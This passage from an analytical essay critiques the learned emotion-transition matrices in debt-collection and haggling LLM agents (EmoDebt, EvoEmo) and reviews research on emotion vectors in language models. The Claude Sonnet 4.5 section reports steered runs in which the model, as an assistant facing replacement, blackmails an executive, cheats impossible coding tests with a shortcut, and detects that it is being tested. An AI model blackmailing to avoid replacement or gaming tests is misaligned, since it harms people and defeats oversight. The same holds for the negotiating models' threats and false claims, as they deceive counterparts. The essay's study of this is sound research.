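where Qᵢⱼ is the average reward of negotiations that contain the move from i to j, counted once for each such move. Since a row must sum to 1, raising one entry means lowering another. Shifting a small probability δ from emotion k to emotion j changes the expected reward by about

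Nᵢ × (Qᵢⱼ − Qᵢₖ) × δ

This is a special case of the policy-gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the agent's surroundings strongly affect which situations it meets, yet their workings do not appear in the derivative. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves the theorem for policies stored as tables when later rewards count for less. In that version too, the derivative is the frequency of a situation times the value of an action in it.

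With the learned matrices, EmoDebt's negotiations last only 3.9 to 6.6 turns on average. The agent draws a new emotion after every turn except the last, so a typical negotiation samples three to six transitions from a matrix with 42 free numbers. The first draw always comes from the neutral row. Under the prior matrix, a four-turn negotiation uses the neutral row 1.4 times on average and the disgust row 0.2 times.

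Learning can widen this gap. In the matrix with the 0.964 entry, the first draw comes from the neutral row and the second nearly always comes from the sad row. Negotiations in that pairing average 4.0 turns, leaving about one more draw. The other five rows contain 30 of the 42 free numbers, but together they supply at most slightly more than one draw per negotiation. The 0.782 entry that Long and colleagues read as controlled de-escalation is in the angry row, one of these five. If the agent moved from sad to angry as often as it does under the prior, it would use the angry row in roughly one negotiation in ten.

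The disgust row matters even less if the agent avoids disgust. Suppose every row in the last matrix gives disgust a probability of 0.02. The agent would use the disgust row about 0.04 times per negotiation, or once in 25 negotiations. Suppose also that moving from disgust to happy, rather than to surprising, raises the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points, a very large effect. Shifting a probability of 0.1 from surprising to happy in the disgust row would raise the overall success rate by 0.04 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.08 percentage points. The same shift in a row that the agent uses 1.4 times per negotiation would raise it by 2.8 points.

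Nobody could detect the smaller difference, 0.08 percentage points, in practice. At a success rate of about 70%, an experimenter would need about 2.6 million negotiations with each matrix before that difference reached two standard errors. A difference of 2.8 points would require about 2,100. EmoDebt tests at most 200 candidate matrices, once each. Most entries in rarely used rows are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the observed outcomes cannot determine their values.

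The search method does not correct for this. The Gaussian process that predicts rewards gives all 49 entries equal weight when it measures the distance between two matrices. A difference in the disgust row therefore counts as much as a difference in the neutral row, and the process may predict different rewards for two matrices that would produce nearly identical negotiations.

### Structure inherited from the prior

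Some of the shared patterns were already in the matrix from which every search began. Averaging each column of the prior matrix shows how readily the seven emotions lead to a given one:

| Next emotion | Average probability in the prior |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.193 |
| Happy | 0.164 |
| Sad | 0.150 |
| Angry | 0.143 |
| Surprising | 0.136 |
| Disgust | 0.107 |
| Fear | 0.107 |

Before any learning, the agent entered neutral most often, and disgust and fear were tied for least often. Each step of the search then weakens these preferences slightly by adding 0.1 to every parameter of the random draw, which pulls the expected value of each entry towards 1/7. After ten steps with no influence from rewards, about half of the original preference would remain, with an expected average of 0.168 for neutral and 0.125 for disgust.

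The learned matrices' avoidance of disgust is weak evidence that disgust harms negotiations, because the search began with a bias against it. Comparing the disgust and fear columns would be more informative. Both started at 0.107, so if the learned matrices still lead to fear fairly often but hardly ever to disgust, that bias can't explain the difference. Long and colleagues mention avoidance only for disgust, which hints at such a difference, but they don't make the comparison.

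The prior explains less about sadness. Under the prior, the agent was more likely on average to move to happy than to sad, and from neutral it moved to happy, surprising, angry and sad with equal probability. A learned preference for sadness after neutrality must therefore have come from the search, through either reward or luck.

### Concentration without any reward

The rows became far more concentrated during the search, but EmoDebt's search would concentrate them even if every negotiation earned the same reward. Long and colleagues, however, use entropy to monitor learning and take a low value as a sign that the policy has converged to specific emotional patterns.

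At each step, the program replaces every row with a random draw centred on the old row. A draw is usually more uneven than its centre, and the next draw is centred on that uneven row, so rows tend to become more uneven with each step. Only the added 0.1 counteracts this.

The settings that Long and colleagues publish are enough to calculate the size of the effect. Let F be the sum of the squared probabilities in a row. F is also the chance that two independent draws from the row produce the same emotion, and it ranges from 0.143 when all seven are equally likely to 1 when the next emotion is certain. For a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters aⱼ add up to A, the expected square of entry j is aⱼ(aⱼ + 1) / (A(A + 1)). In EmoDebt, aⱼ is 10pⱼ + 0.1 and A is 10.7. Adding up the seven entries gives the expected value after one step:

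F′ = (100F + 12.77) / 125.19 ≈ 0.799F + 0.102

The rows of the prior matrix have an average F of 0.164. By this formula, the average rises to 0.233 after one step, 0.395 after five and 0.471 after ten.

F can only be converted into an entropy approximately. If the rows after ten steps resemble draws from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with the same F, their expected entropy is about 1.0, and the average over a matrix's seven rows has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Three of the four reported averages (0.892, 0.881 and 1.023) are therefore about what chance would produce. The fourth, 0.482, is about four standard deviations below the expected value.

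The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that EmoDebt ran as the printed algorithm describes, accepting one draw per step for ten steps. Its search can stop early, and it returns the best matrix it recorded, which may come from an earlier step. After only five steps, the expected entropy would be about 1.19, and the averages of 0.892 and 0.881 would look low as well. The second assumption is that the logarithms are natural. Long and colleagues write only "log", and with base 2 all four averages would be clearly below the chance level. The third is that the choice among the 20 candidates is unrelated to how concentrated they are. EmoDebt's selection formula favours candidates whose rewards are uncertain, and these tend to be unusual matrices, so selection might add some concentration without any real gain in reward.

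With these reservations, the same calculation applies to the entries that Long and colleagues single out. The disgust row of the last matrix, in which two emotions share 97% of the probability, has an F of about 0.49, close to the 0.47 expected by chance after ten steps. The row looks deliberately designed, but almost any row would have had one or two dominant emotions by then, and a reader could have thought of a tactical explanation for most combinations.

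The 0.964 entry is harder to attribute to chance. It is in the neutral row, which the agent uses in every negotiation, and under the same approximation there is only about a 5% chance that any of the four neutral rows would contain an entry that large. The chance is about 30% across all 196 entries in the four matrices. The entry also belongs to the one matrix whose average entropy is far below the chance level.

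Chance can also produce hubs and avoided emotions. After ten random steps, the average probability of moving to a given emotion would be about 0.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 across matrices. With seven emotions, a single matrix will usually have at least one that looks like a hub and one that looks avoided.

Researchers who study related search methods call this effect genetic drift. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms keep a table of probabilities, use it to generate candidate solutions, and update it from the best candidates. *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (2023) describes drift as the movement of a probability towards 0 or 1 through random fluctuations, without a clear signal from the objective. Doerr (2019) studied how long this takes for a variable with no effect on the result in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*. In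 one simple algorithm, the expected number of steps grows in proportion to the number of selected candidates, so drift is faster when fewer are kept, and EmoDebt keeps only one.

A bound proved in *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* gives an idea of the numbers needed to prevent drift. It applies to a variable with r possible values, each starting with probability 1/r. If the variable doesn't affect the result, the chance that one of these probabilities moves by at least half its starting value within T steps is at most

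2 exp(−μ / (12Tr + 4r/3))

where μ is the number of candidates selected at each step. For seven values and ten steps, keeping this bound below 5% takes a μ of about 3,100. The algorithm in the proof differs from EmoDebt's, and the bound is cautious, so smaller numbers might be enough. But the gap between 3,100 and 1 is large.

### One entry for many situations

Long and colleagues call the learned strategies "context-aware". Their method learns a separate matrix for each pairing of models, so the matrices may reflect differences between opponents. Within a negotiation, though, no entry depends on what the debtor says or offers.

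Each entry is a compromise across all the situations in which the agent has a given emotion. Suppose a sad message raises the chance of agreement by 10 percentage points when the debtor pleads hardship and lowers it by 10 when the debtor is stalling. If the two kinds of debtor are equally common, moving to sadness has no average effect, so it gives the search no signal to favour or avoid it. If three debtors plead hardship for every one who stalls, the average effect is a gain of 5 points and the best entry is higher. Only the mix of debtors has changed, not their psychology. A reader cannot tell from the matrix alone whether an effect is weak or two strong effects cancel out.

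Rules that depend on the client's emotion are easier to interpret as responses. The first version of *EQ-Negotiator*, which uses a hand-set payoff table, answers a fearful client in a neutral tone, so readers can see that the fear prompted the reply. But the system must first recognise the emotion. The best of three language models tested on this task reached an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, of 90.91% on hand-labelled credit dialogues. Some replies will therefore respond to an emotion that the client didn't express.

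EmoMAS learns responses of this kind, but it needs a table with 2,744 entries. In Long and colleagues' debt experiments, negotiations that used only the Q-learning adviser lasted 15.8 rounds on average. Even if the table carried over across all 100 debt cases, it would receive about 1,600 updates, fewer than one per entry. Many of these updates would go to common situations, leaving the entries for rare ones unchanged.

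EmoMAS initially fills the table with small random values, and entries that never receive an update keep them. The values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the usual notation, a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. A difference of 0.1 is enough to make one emotion 2.7 times as likely as another, so an untrained table would already appear to have emotional preferences. Adding context makes each entry easier to interpret as a response, but leaves much less evidence that the entry reflects anything learned.

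### Different matrices, equal rewards

The learned matrices can still be useful even if their entries are hard to interpret. Long and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini against itself with emotional transitions explored at random. This version reached agreement in 72.8% of cases, compared with 99.7% for the learned policy, so some of what the search found must matter. Agreed repayment periods averaged 8.3 times the creditor's target without emotion labels, 3.6 times with random transitions and 1.7 times with learned ones. Much of the improvement in repayment time thus appeared without any particular pattern of emotions, although the random version may have settled only the easier cases.

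Matrices with different entries can perform the same task well. The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem for predictive models in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) explains that models that perform about equally well on the same task may rely on different features, which makes it difficult to say which features are important for the task itself.

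In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for the Rashomon effect in agents that choose a series of actions. They trained several neural networks to imitate the same expert, starting each from different random values. They then used a model checker, a program that works out every situation a policy can reach and its probability, to find networks with identical behaviour. Some of these networks differed in the inputs they relied on most. They describe the kind of case in which one policy might give most weight to fuel and another to location, although both always choose the same action.

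EmoDebt's matrix has no hidden layer of this sort, but unused rows create a similar situation. If no emotion ever led to disgust, changing the disgust row would not affect the negotiations. The row could show a quick return to happiness or a slide into anger, and neither would describe anything the agent does. EmoDebt's smoothing keeps all transitions possible, so different disgust rows would be only approximately equivalent.

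Policies that behave differently can also earn the same reward. Gross and colleagues treat this as well known and distinguish it from their own finding. In *EvoEmo*, Long and colleagues varied a "temperature" that controls how random the buyer's emotional transitions are. At a temperature of 0.5, buyers saved 36.7% of the asking price in 7.5 rounds, and at 1.0 they saved 41.5% in 10.3 rounds. For these averages, EvoEmo's reward formula with a scaling factor of 1 gives 0.122 and 0.125. The formula measures savings against the seller's margin instead of the asking price, so the true rewards would differ, but their ratio should be similar. Such a reward would give a search little basis for choosing between the steadier policy and the more erratic one.

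With only one published matrix per pairing, readers cannot tell which entries all good policies share and which arose by chance in a single search. The sympathy reading holds only if the 0.964 entry reflects an opening that works better than the alternatives. An early move to happiness or anger might have worked just as well, and the search might have settled on one of those with different random draws.

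### Patterns that recur

The best defence of the published interpretations is that some patterns appear in more than one matrix. *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* proves that, when a variable has no effect on the result, the expected value of each probability after a step equals its present value. It also proves that when one value is never worse than the alternatives, its probability tends to be at least as high as it would be under drift alone. EmoDebt's draws also leave the expected probabilities nearly unchanged, with a slight pull towards 1/7. Drift may make one emotion dominate a row, but the dominant emotion should vary between runs. If the same emotion repeatedly dominates, reward is a likely reason.

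The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the four matrices agree. Long and colleagues report the move from neutral to sad in "multiple configurations" without giving a number. If each emotion were equally likely to become the largest entry in the neutral row by chance, the probability that some emotion would be largest in at least two matrices is 65%, in at least three 7%, and in all four 0.3%. Agreement between only two would therefore mean very little. The starting probabilities in the neutral row were not quite equal, but close enough for this comparison.

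The runs were not fully independent, because they all started from the same prior. Recurrence is therefore weaker evidence for patterns that the prior already favoured, such as the use of neutral as a hub or the avoidance of disgust. Repeating the search for the same pairing from different starting matrices would separate inherited patterns from learned ones.

Of the published readings, the move from neutral to sad has the most support. It is in the row the agent uses most, and the prior did not favour it over happiness, surprise or anger. Its largest value is also unlikely to be luck, and it recurs to some extent. The disgust transitions have the least support because they come from a row the agent rarely uses and are about as concentrated as expected by chance.

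Even a real preference for sadness would not show that sadness works through sympathy. The collector with the 0.964 entry was negotiating with GPT-5-mini. *EvoEmo*, by Long and colleagues, reports that in price negotiations GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to buyers who expressed anger or disgust and held firm against sadness and fear. DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers were more susceptible to sadness. Both results can be true, because buying goods is a different task from collecting debts and the *EvoEmo* buyers kept one emotion throughout instead of switching. But the simplest basis for the sympathy reading would be a general tendency of GPT-5-mini to yield to sad counterparts, and that tendency did not appear when the same model was selling.

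## What a language model does when told to express an emotion

A transition matrix outputs a single word. A language model receives that word and writes a message, and the counterpart sees only the message. Explaining why a high probability for "sad" helps would require knowing what the language model writes when told to be sad and how the counterpart reacts.

### From a word to an offer

In *EvoEmo*, the price-haggling system, the program turns the drawn emotion into an instruction such as "You feel [angry]." and adds it to the buyer's prompt. The buyer's language model then writes the whole message, including any new offer. The instruction leaves the model to decide the price, the reason for the anger and whether to threaten to walk away.

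Long and colleagues call emotion labels a "deterministic steering mechanism". That is too strong, since the same label can lead to many different messages. The expected reward after a label e is a sum over every message m that the model might write:

expected reward after e = Σ P(m | e, conversation) × V(m)

V(m) is the average reward after the counterpart reads message m. The matrix determines only how often e occurs. Suppose every angry message contains either a firm counteroffer, which leads to agreement 90% of the time, or an ultimatum, which leads to agreement 50% of the time. A model that puts ultimatums in a quarter of its angry messages would reach agreement 80% of the time, and one that puts them in three quarters would reach it 60% of the time. The best matrix entry for "angry" could therefore differ between the two models even against the same counterpart.

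Language models also use tactics that no emotion label specifies. Long and colleagues describe sellers who threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others who made false claims about a product's condition. They attribute these tactics to EvoEmo's optimization, but EvoEmo evolved only the buyers' policies, and the sellers received no emotional instructions. The threats must have come from the sellers' language models, perhaps in response to what the buyers wrote. Reading a transition matrix would not reveal these threats or false claims.

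### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence on how emotion concepts affect a language model internally comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers looked for the direction in which activations shift when a text involves a particular emotion, and called this direction an emotion vector.

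They started with 171 emotion words. For each one, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories, under instructions never to use the word or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across emotions:

v(e) = average activation in stories about e − average across all emotions

They then removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues. One check used messages that differed only in a number. As the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors were evidently responding to what the message meant, since its wording hardly changed.

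The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations as it ran, a method called steering. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is one-twentieth as long as a typical activation, and a negative strength reverses its direction.

Steering changed the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked Claude to choose between activities in 4,032 pairings of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, 212 points turn an even contest into a 77% chance of winning. Some of this effect may come from confusion. At the steering strength the researchers used, 0.5, the model steered with "blissful" wrote about brightening someone's day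 when asked to describe defrauding elderly people.

The experiments on misconduct used much weaker steering. In one, the model played an email assistant called Alex, which learned that its company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could pass the tests only with a shortcut that would fail on other lists. The table shows how often the model chose blackmail or the shortcut.

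| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version detected that it was being tested and so did not blackmail anyone. The paper reports the figures for one scenario, but Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the 22% as the rate across a whole set of scenarios.

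### Strength and visible tone

Stronger steering did not always produce larger effects. Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers moved the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1. But when they steered toward anger, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025. At higher strengths, Alex told the entire company about the affair and so lost its leverage, which lowered the blackmail rate even though this conduct was arguably worse.

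Pleasant and unpleasant emotions did not have opposite effects either. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, while steering away from "nervous" increased it. If emotion labels work similarly, nobody could infer the effect of "angry" from that of "sad" just because both are negative. EmoDebt's labels also have no strength setting, so the same word might produce mild irritation in one language model and a destructive outburst in another.

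A model's tone can also be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour. When the researchers steered towards "desperate" in the list-adding task, the model cheated while its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also led to cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. In a simpler test, they steered with "angry" at a strength of 0.5 and had the model complete sentences. It completed "He feels" with "angry", but after "I feel" it wrote that it was functioning properly.

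The researchers also studied dialogues in which a character hid one emotion behind another. The vectors they extracted from these dialogues represented the denial of an emotion. Steering towards hidden fear made a character who had received a death threat insist that he wasn't afraid of anything. While Alex drafted its polite blackmail email, the hidden anger vector was active and the ordinary anger vector was low. But steering with these vectors had little or no effect on blackmail rates, which is evidence against interpreting them as suppressed emotions that drive behaviour.

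These findings make it less clear that a negotiating agent stays angry between one message and the next. A transition matrix treats the current emotion as a state that lasts until the next draw, but in Claude, emotion vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the text the model was processing. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotional state. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of test cases, depending on the type of dialogue, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers don't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed. In EmoDebt, the only certain traces of an angry turn are the program's record of the label and the angry message itself, which the language model can read again on its next turn.

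Sofroniew and colleagues steered activations directly, so their results do not show what an instruction such as "You feel angry" would do. They also found that the vectors' activity just before a reply predicted the reply's emotional content, with a correlation of 0.87. Someone with access to a negotiating model's activations could therefore check whether each emotion label activates the expected vector and whether the model's offers change with it. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini, the models in EmoDebt, so outside researchers would have to run this test on another model.

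### Smaller models

Steering also changes the emotional tone of text from much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) tested nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons. The study supports the claim that emotion vectors control expression, but it measured only activations and text and did not test decisions such as blackmail, cheating or bargaining.

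The effect of stronger steering varied with the type of model. In GPT-2, the classifier's probability of anger dropped from 0.945 to 0.041 when Jeong raised the strength of a calming vector from 0.01 to 0.02. GPT-2 and Gemma-2 still wrote coherent text under the strongest steering. Gemma-3 got stuck repeating words such as "contentment", and the Llama and Qwen models became incoherent, with Qwen sometimes switching to Chinese.

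Jeong also reports that no model represented opposite emotions as opposite directions. Jeong measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite vectors. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.322. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method does not carry over to small models, but a difference in method could explain the result. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across emotions, whereas Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, so anything that all emotional stories have in common stays in Jeong's vectors and makes them more alike.

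A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the happy and sad vectors each combine a shared part of length 1.4 with a part of length 1, and that the parts of length 1 are exact opposites. If the shared part is at right angles to the others, the cosine similarity is

(1.4² − 1) / (1.4² + 1) = 0.32

This is almost exactly Jeong's figure, so small models may represent happiness and sadness as opposites after all. Subtracting the average across emotions from Jeong's vectors would settle the question. (Jeong also states that Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, a different technique, but the paper describes averaged activations.)

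### Emotion in a gambling task

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no general effect of emotional prompts on a model's decisions, although the Anthropic results might suggest one. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw but make money overall. Ho and colleagues based their study on an earlier experiment with people, in which happy players improved quickly in the early rounds and sad players improved more gradually.

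To induce an emotion, the researchers had each model imagine and describe a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. They put this description into the conversation before the game. Four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters each played the game in three agent designs. The Query agent received a list of past results, the ReAct agent also reasoned briefly before each choice, and the Reflexion agent kept notes on its strategy.

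Most comparisons between emotional and neutral runs showed no significant difference in how often the agents chose the good decks, but the test was not very sensitive. With 18 independent runs in each condition, a standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly one standard deviation and about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The results are evidence against a large effect across all models, but they do not rule out moderate ones.

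Anger did affect some agents, in ways that depended on the model and the design:

- With the Query design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, where settling means choosing the same deck three times in a row. The p-value of 0.0003 is low enough to survive a correction for testing all 12 combinations of model and design.
- In the same design, anger made GPT-oss-20b explore more and settle later.
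- With the Reflexion design, when GPT-oss-20b had chosen mostly bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it tended to recover less in the next 20 if it was angry. This pattern was significant only for GPT-oss-20b.

Ho and colleagues state in their abstract that anger makes language-model agents less sensitive to penalties. Their evidence comes mostly from GPT-oss-20b. The changes in early exploration did not reliably make later choices better or worse.

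### Why both results can hold

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model's activations throughout the blackmail test, at strengths they chose, whereas Ho and colleagues supplied one scene at the start, followed by up to 100 rounds of wins and losses. If emotion vectors mainly track the current text, as they do in Claude, the scene may have had little influence by the time the model was comparing payouts. Anger's effects appeared mostly in the early rounds, which would fit this explanation, but Ho and colleagues did not measure activations.

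The choice of emotions also matters, because the largest effects in Claude came from desperation and calm, which the gambling study did not include. The gambling task has good and bad choices and gives feedback after every draw, so an agent can recover from a poor start. Alex had to make a single decision under time pressure, without that feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also a leading commercial model, while Ho and colleagues used small open models.

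EmoDebt's labels fall between these interventions. Like the imagined scene, a label is only text in a prompt, but the program supplies a new one on every turn, and the negotiations are short. More importantly, a sad collector might offer the same repayment terms as a neutral one and still get a better deal because the debtor responds differently to the wording. The gambling task can't detect this kind of effect because the player's tone doesn't affect the cards.

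### Different counterparts, different effects

The effect of an emotion also depends on which model receives it. In Long and colleagues' fixed-emotion tests for *EvoEmo*, GPT-5-mini sellers yielded to anger and disgust, while DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers were more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini-2.5-Pro sellers barely responded to negative emotions, though buyers with evolved policies still did better against them.

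These comparisons use only 20 sales. Long and colleagues also contradict themselves about DeepSeek. They write that sadness and fear improved savings across different buyer models, but also that only GPT-5-mini buyers used emotions successfully against DeepSeek sellers. If the second statement is right, the effect depends on the model that writes the emotional message as well as the one that reads it.

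The best emotion also depends on the measure of success. Negative emotions sometimes got buyers a lower price, but positive ones led to agreement more often. Long and colleagues attribute this to negative emotions being more likely to make talks break down. A reward based mainly on price could therefore favour anger where one based mainly on agreement would favour happiness, even with the same buyer and seller.

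A finding in the Anthropic study may help explain why some models give in to anger. Claude represents the other speaker's emotions separately from the current speaker's. Its vector for anger in the other speaker was most similar to its own vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". When the researchers steered Claude with this vector after a plain greeting, it apologised for an inconvenience nobody had mentioned. The vector for nervousness in the other speaker was closest to "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated".

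A seller with similar associations might concede to an angry buyer and become harder on a nervous one. But the similarities were modest, with cosines of about 0.3, and Sofroniew and colleagues caution that some may be artefacts of the dialogues Claude wrote for the study. To explain the sellers' behaviour this way, someone would need to find the same associations in the seller models and show that changing them changes the concessions.

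### Choosing an emotion and expressing it

In *EmoDistill*, Long and colleagues tested single emotions more systematically, using debt collection negotiations. They told a negotiating model to express one of 28 emotions and ran the same 20 cases 20 times with each, for 400 negotiations per emotion. Several of the emotions produced scores significantly different from the model's scores without an emotion label.

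Long and colleagues present this as a test of whether emotions affect negotiation or merely change the wording. But the scores came from a language-model judge that rated each message, so they don't show whether debtors repaid sooner. The rubric they describe gives higher scores for firm demands and concrete proposals, and lower scores for giving in. An emotion could therefore score well by making the collector sound tougher, even if the debtor conceded nothing. With 28 emotions and the usual 5% threshold, one or two significant differences would also be likely by chance.

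Their argument that choosing an emotion and expressing it are separate skills is more convincing. They point out that choosing anger doesn't determine whether the message will contain a credible refusal, a sensible number or an unjustified ultimatum. Fear may signal useful urgency at one point in a negotiation and weakness at another. Their results support this distinction. In most settings, the full system, with its trained writer, did better than the same emotion selector paired with an unmodified language model. Both versions used the same rule for choosing emotions, so that rule alone can't explain the difference.

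EmoDebt's matrix covers only the choice of emotion. An experimenter could test whether "sad" works through the message's tone or its offer by having the model rewrite only the tone while the offer stays fixed, then varying the offer while the tone stays fixed.

### How far the words share their meaning

Models and people organise emotion words in similar ways. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues found that the two main dimensions of variation in Claude's emotion vectors roughly match these. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the correlation with those ratings was 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Squared, these figures give a shared variation of about two thirds for valence and less than half for arousal. The researchers were not surprised, since they expect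 even simple models of word meaning to show a similar structure.

Smaller models match people less closely. Ho and colleagues had six models rate emotional scenes that the models themselves had written. All six placed the emotions in roughly the right regions, but they rated anger and anxiety as more intense than people do. Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini gave overlapping ratings to anger and sadness, so an instruction to be angry might produce something that a person would call sad. Because each model rated its own scenes, the study can't separate errors in writing an emotion from errors in judging it.

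Emotions with the same name may also work differently in humans and models. Human emotions usually last for some time and involve the body, whereas Claude's emotion vectors apply equally to the assistant, the user and fictional characters, and change with the text. Anthropic still recommends some reasoning about the model in human terms, because "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern that affects what the model does. That justification depends on having measured the pattern, and nobody has shown which internal patterns the word "sad" activates in EmoDebt's prompts.

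The boundaries between EmoDebt's labels may not match those inside a model. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted Claude's 171 emotions into ten groups, "surprised", "disgusted" and "afraid" fell into the same group of 41, along with "amazed" and "embarrassed", while "angry", "sad" and "happy" each fell into a different group. If GPT-4o-mini has a similar structure, a move from disgust to surprise might change EmoDebt's messages less than a move from disgust to anger. All seven labels have equal standing in the matrix, so we can't tell from it which changes of emotion the debtor would notice.

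## Whether human psychology explains the learned patterns

Language models learn from human writing, so a learned emotional policy may work on them for the same reasons it would work on people. EmoDebt draws on research into how one emotion follows another within a person for its prior matrix, but its reward depends on how an opponent responds to the emotion displayed. So the policy that earns the most reward need not resemble how a person's emotions naturally change.

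### How one emotion follows another

The main psychological study behind the prior is *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions* (Thornton and Tamir, 2017). It used three existing sets of experience-sampling data, in which people report their feelings repeatedly during daily life, to measure how often each emotion leads to each of the others. It found that people can estimate these rates accurately. The similarity between two emotions did not fully explain this accuracy, so people seem to know something about the order of emotions beyond which ones are alike.

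Turning such findings into a transition matrix takes some improvisation. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* describes a rating task in which participants see two emotions and rate from 0% to 100% how likely a person is to move from one to the other. Participants rate each pair separately, so the ratings for one starting emotion need not add up to 100%, whereas each row of a transition matrix must. Long and colleagues don't explain how they derived their 49 entries from the research.

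The time scale also differs. In *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) had 62 people rate transitions among 37 emotions over intervals from 15 minutes to four days, and the ratings became less certain as the interval grew. Each step in EmoDebt is a single message, and over such a short interval the current emotion should usually persist. Under the prior, though, an angry collector stays angry with a probability of only 0.25, so its anger lasts an average of 1 / (1 − 0.25), or 1.33 messages, which would seem erratic in a person.

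### Which displays win concessions

*Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes an experiment that separated an opponent's emotion from the opponent's offers. In the experiment, 128 students in Amsterdam each played a seller of mobile phones and bargained by computer over price, warranty and service contract. They thought the buyer was another student, but a program made the same series of offers to everyone. After rounds 1, 3 and 5, the sellers read a note saying what the buyer supposedly intended to offer next. One group's notes included an angry remark, such as "this offer makes me really angry", another group's included a happy remark, and a third group's contained only the intended offer.

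| Buyer's emotion | Seller's average demand (of 760 points) | Seller's concessions, rounds 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 |
| None shown | 540 | 173 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 |

Sellers who faced an angry buyer reported more anger themselves, yet they conceded more. If they had simply caught the buyer's mood, they should have bargained harder. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, attribute the concessions to tracking, in which negotiators use an opponent's emotion to judge how far the opponent will go. An angry buyer seems close to their limit, so the seller concedes to save the deal.

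The sellers had good reason to believe the anger, because the experimenters told them the buyer didn't know that sellers could read these notes. A debtor that receives an angry message from EmoDebt has no such assurance and could take the anger for a bluff.

Anger can also backfire. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) found that anger about an offer drew larger concessions than happiness did, while anger at the person drew smaller ones. *Infuriating Impasses* (Yip and Schweinsberg, 2017) reports three studies in which people with angry counterparts were more likely to walk away, partly because they inferred that the counterpart was selfish. Van Kleef's sellers had a strong reason to stay because only those who reached an agreement could enter the prize lottery. EmoDebt's label "angry" does not distinguish anger about an offer from anger at the person, so two messages written under that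 label would be expected to have opposite effects, based on the human findings.

Two studies examined changing emotions, which are closer to what a transition matrix produces. *Understanding Emotional Transitions* (Filipowicz, Barsade and Melwani, 2011) compared negotiating partners who went from happy to angry with partners who were angry throughout, in two negotiations by computer and one face to face. Participants accepted worse terms from the partners who became angry, yet liked them better.

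*The advantages of being unpredictable* (Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments on emotional inconsistency. In the first, a face-to-face negotiation, one party either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. The second used angry and happy messages from a simulated opponent, and the third used a written scenario in which anger alternated with disappointment. People conceded more to inconsistent opponents in all three experiments, and their feeling of having less control accounted statistically for the effect.

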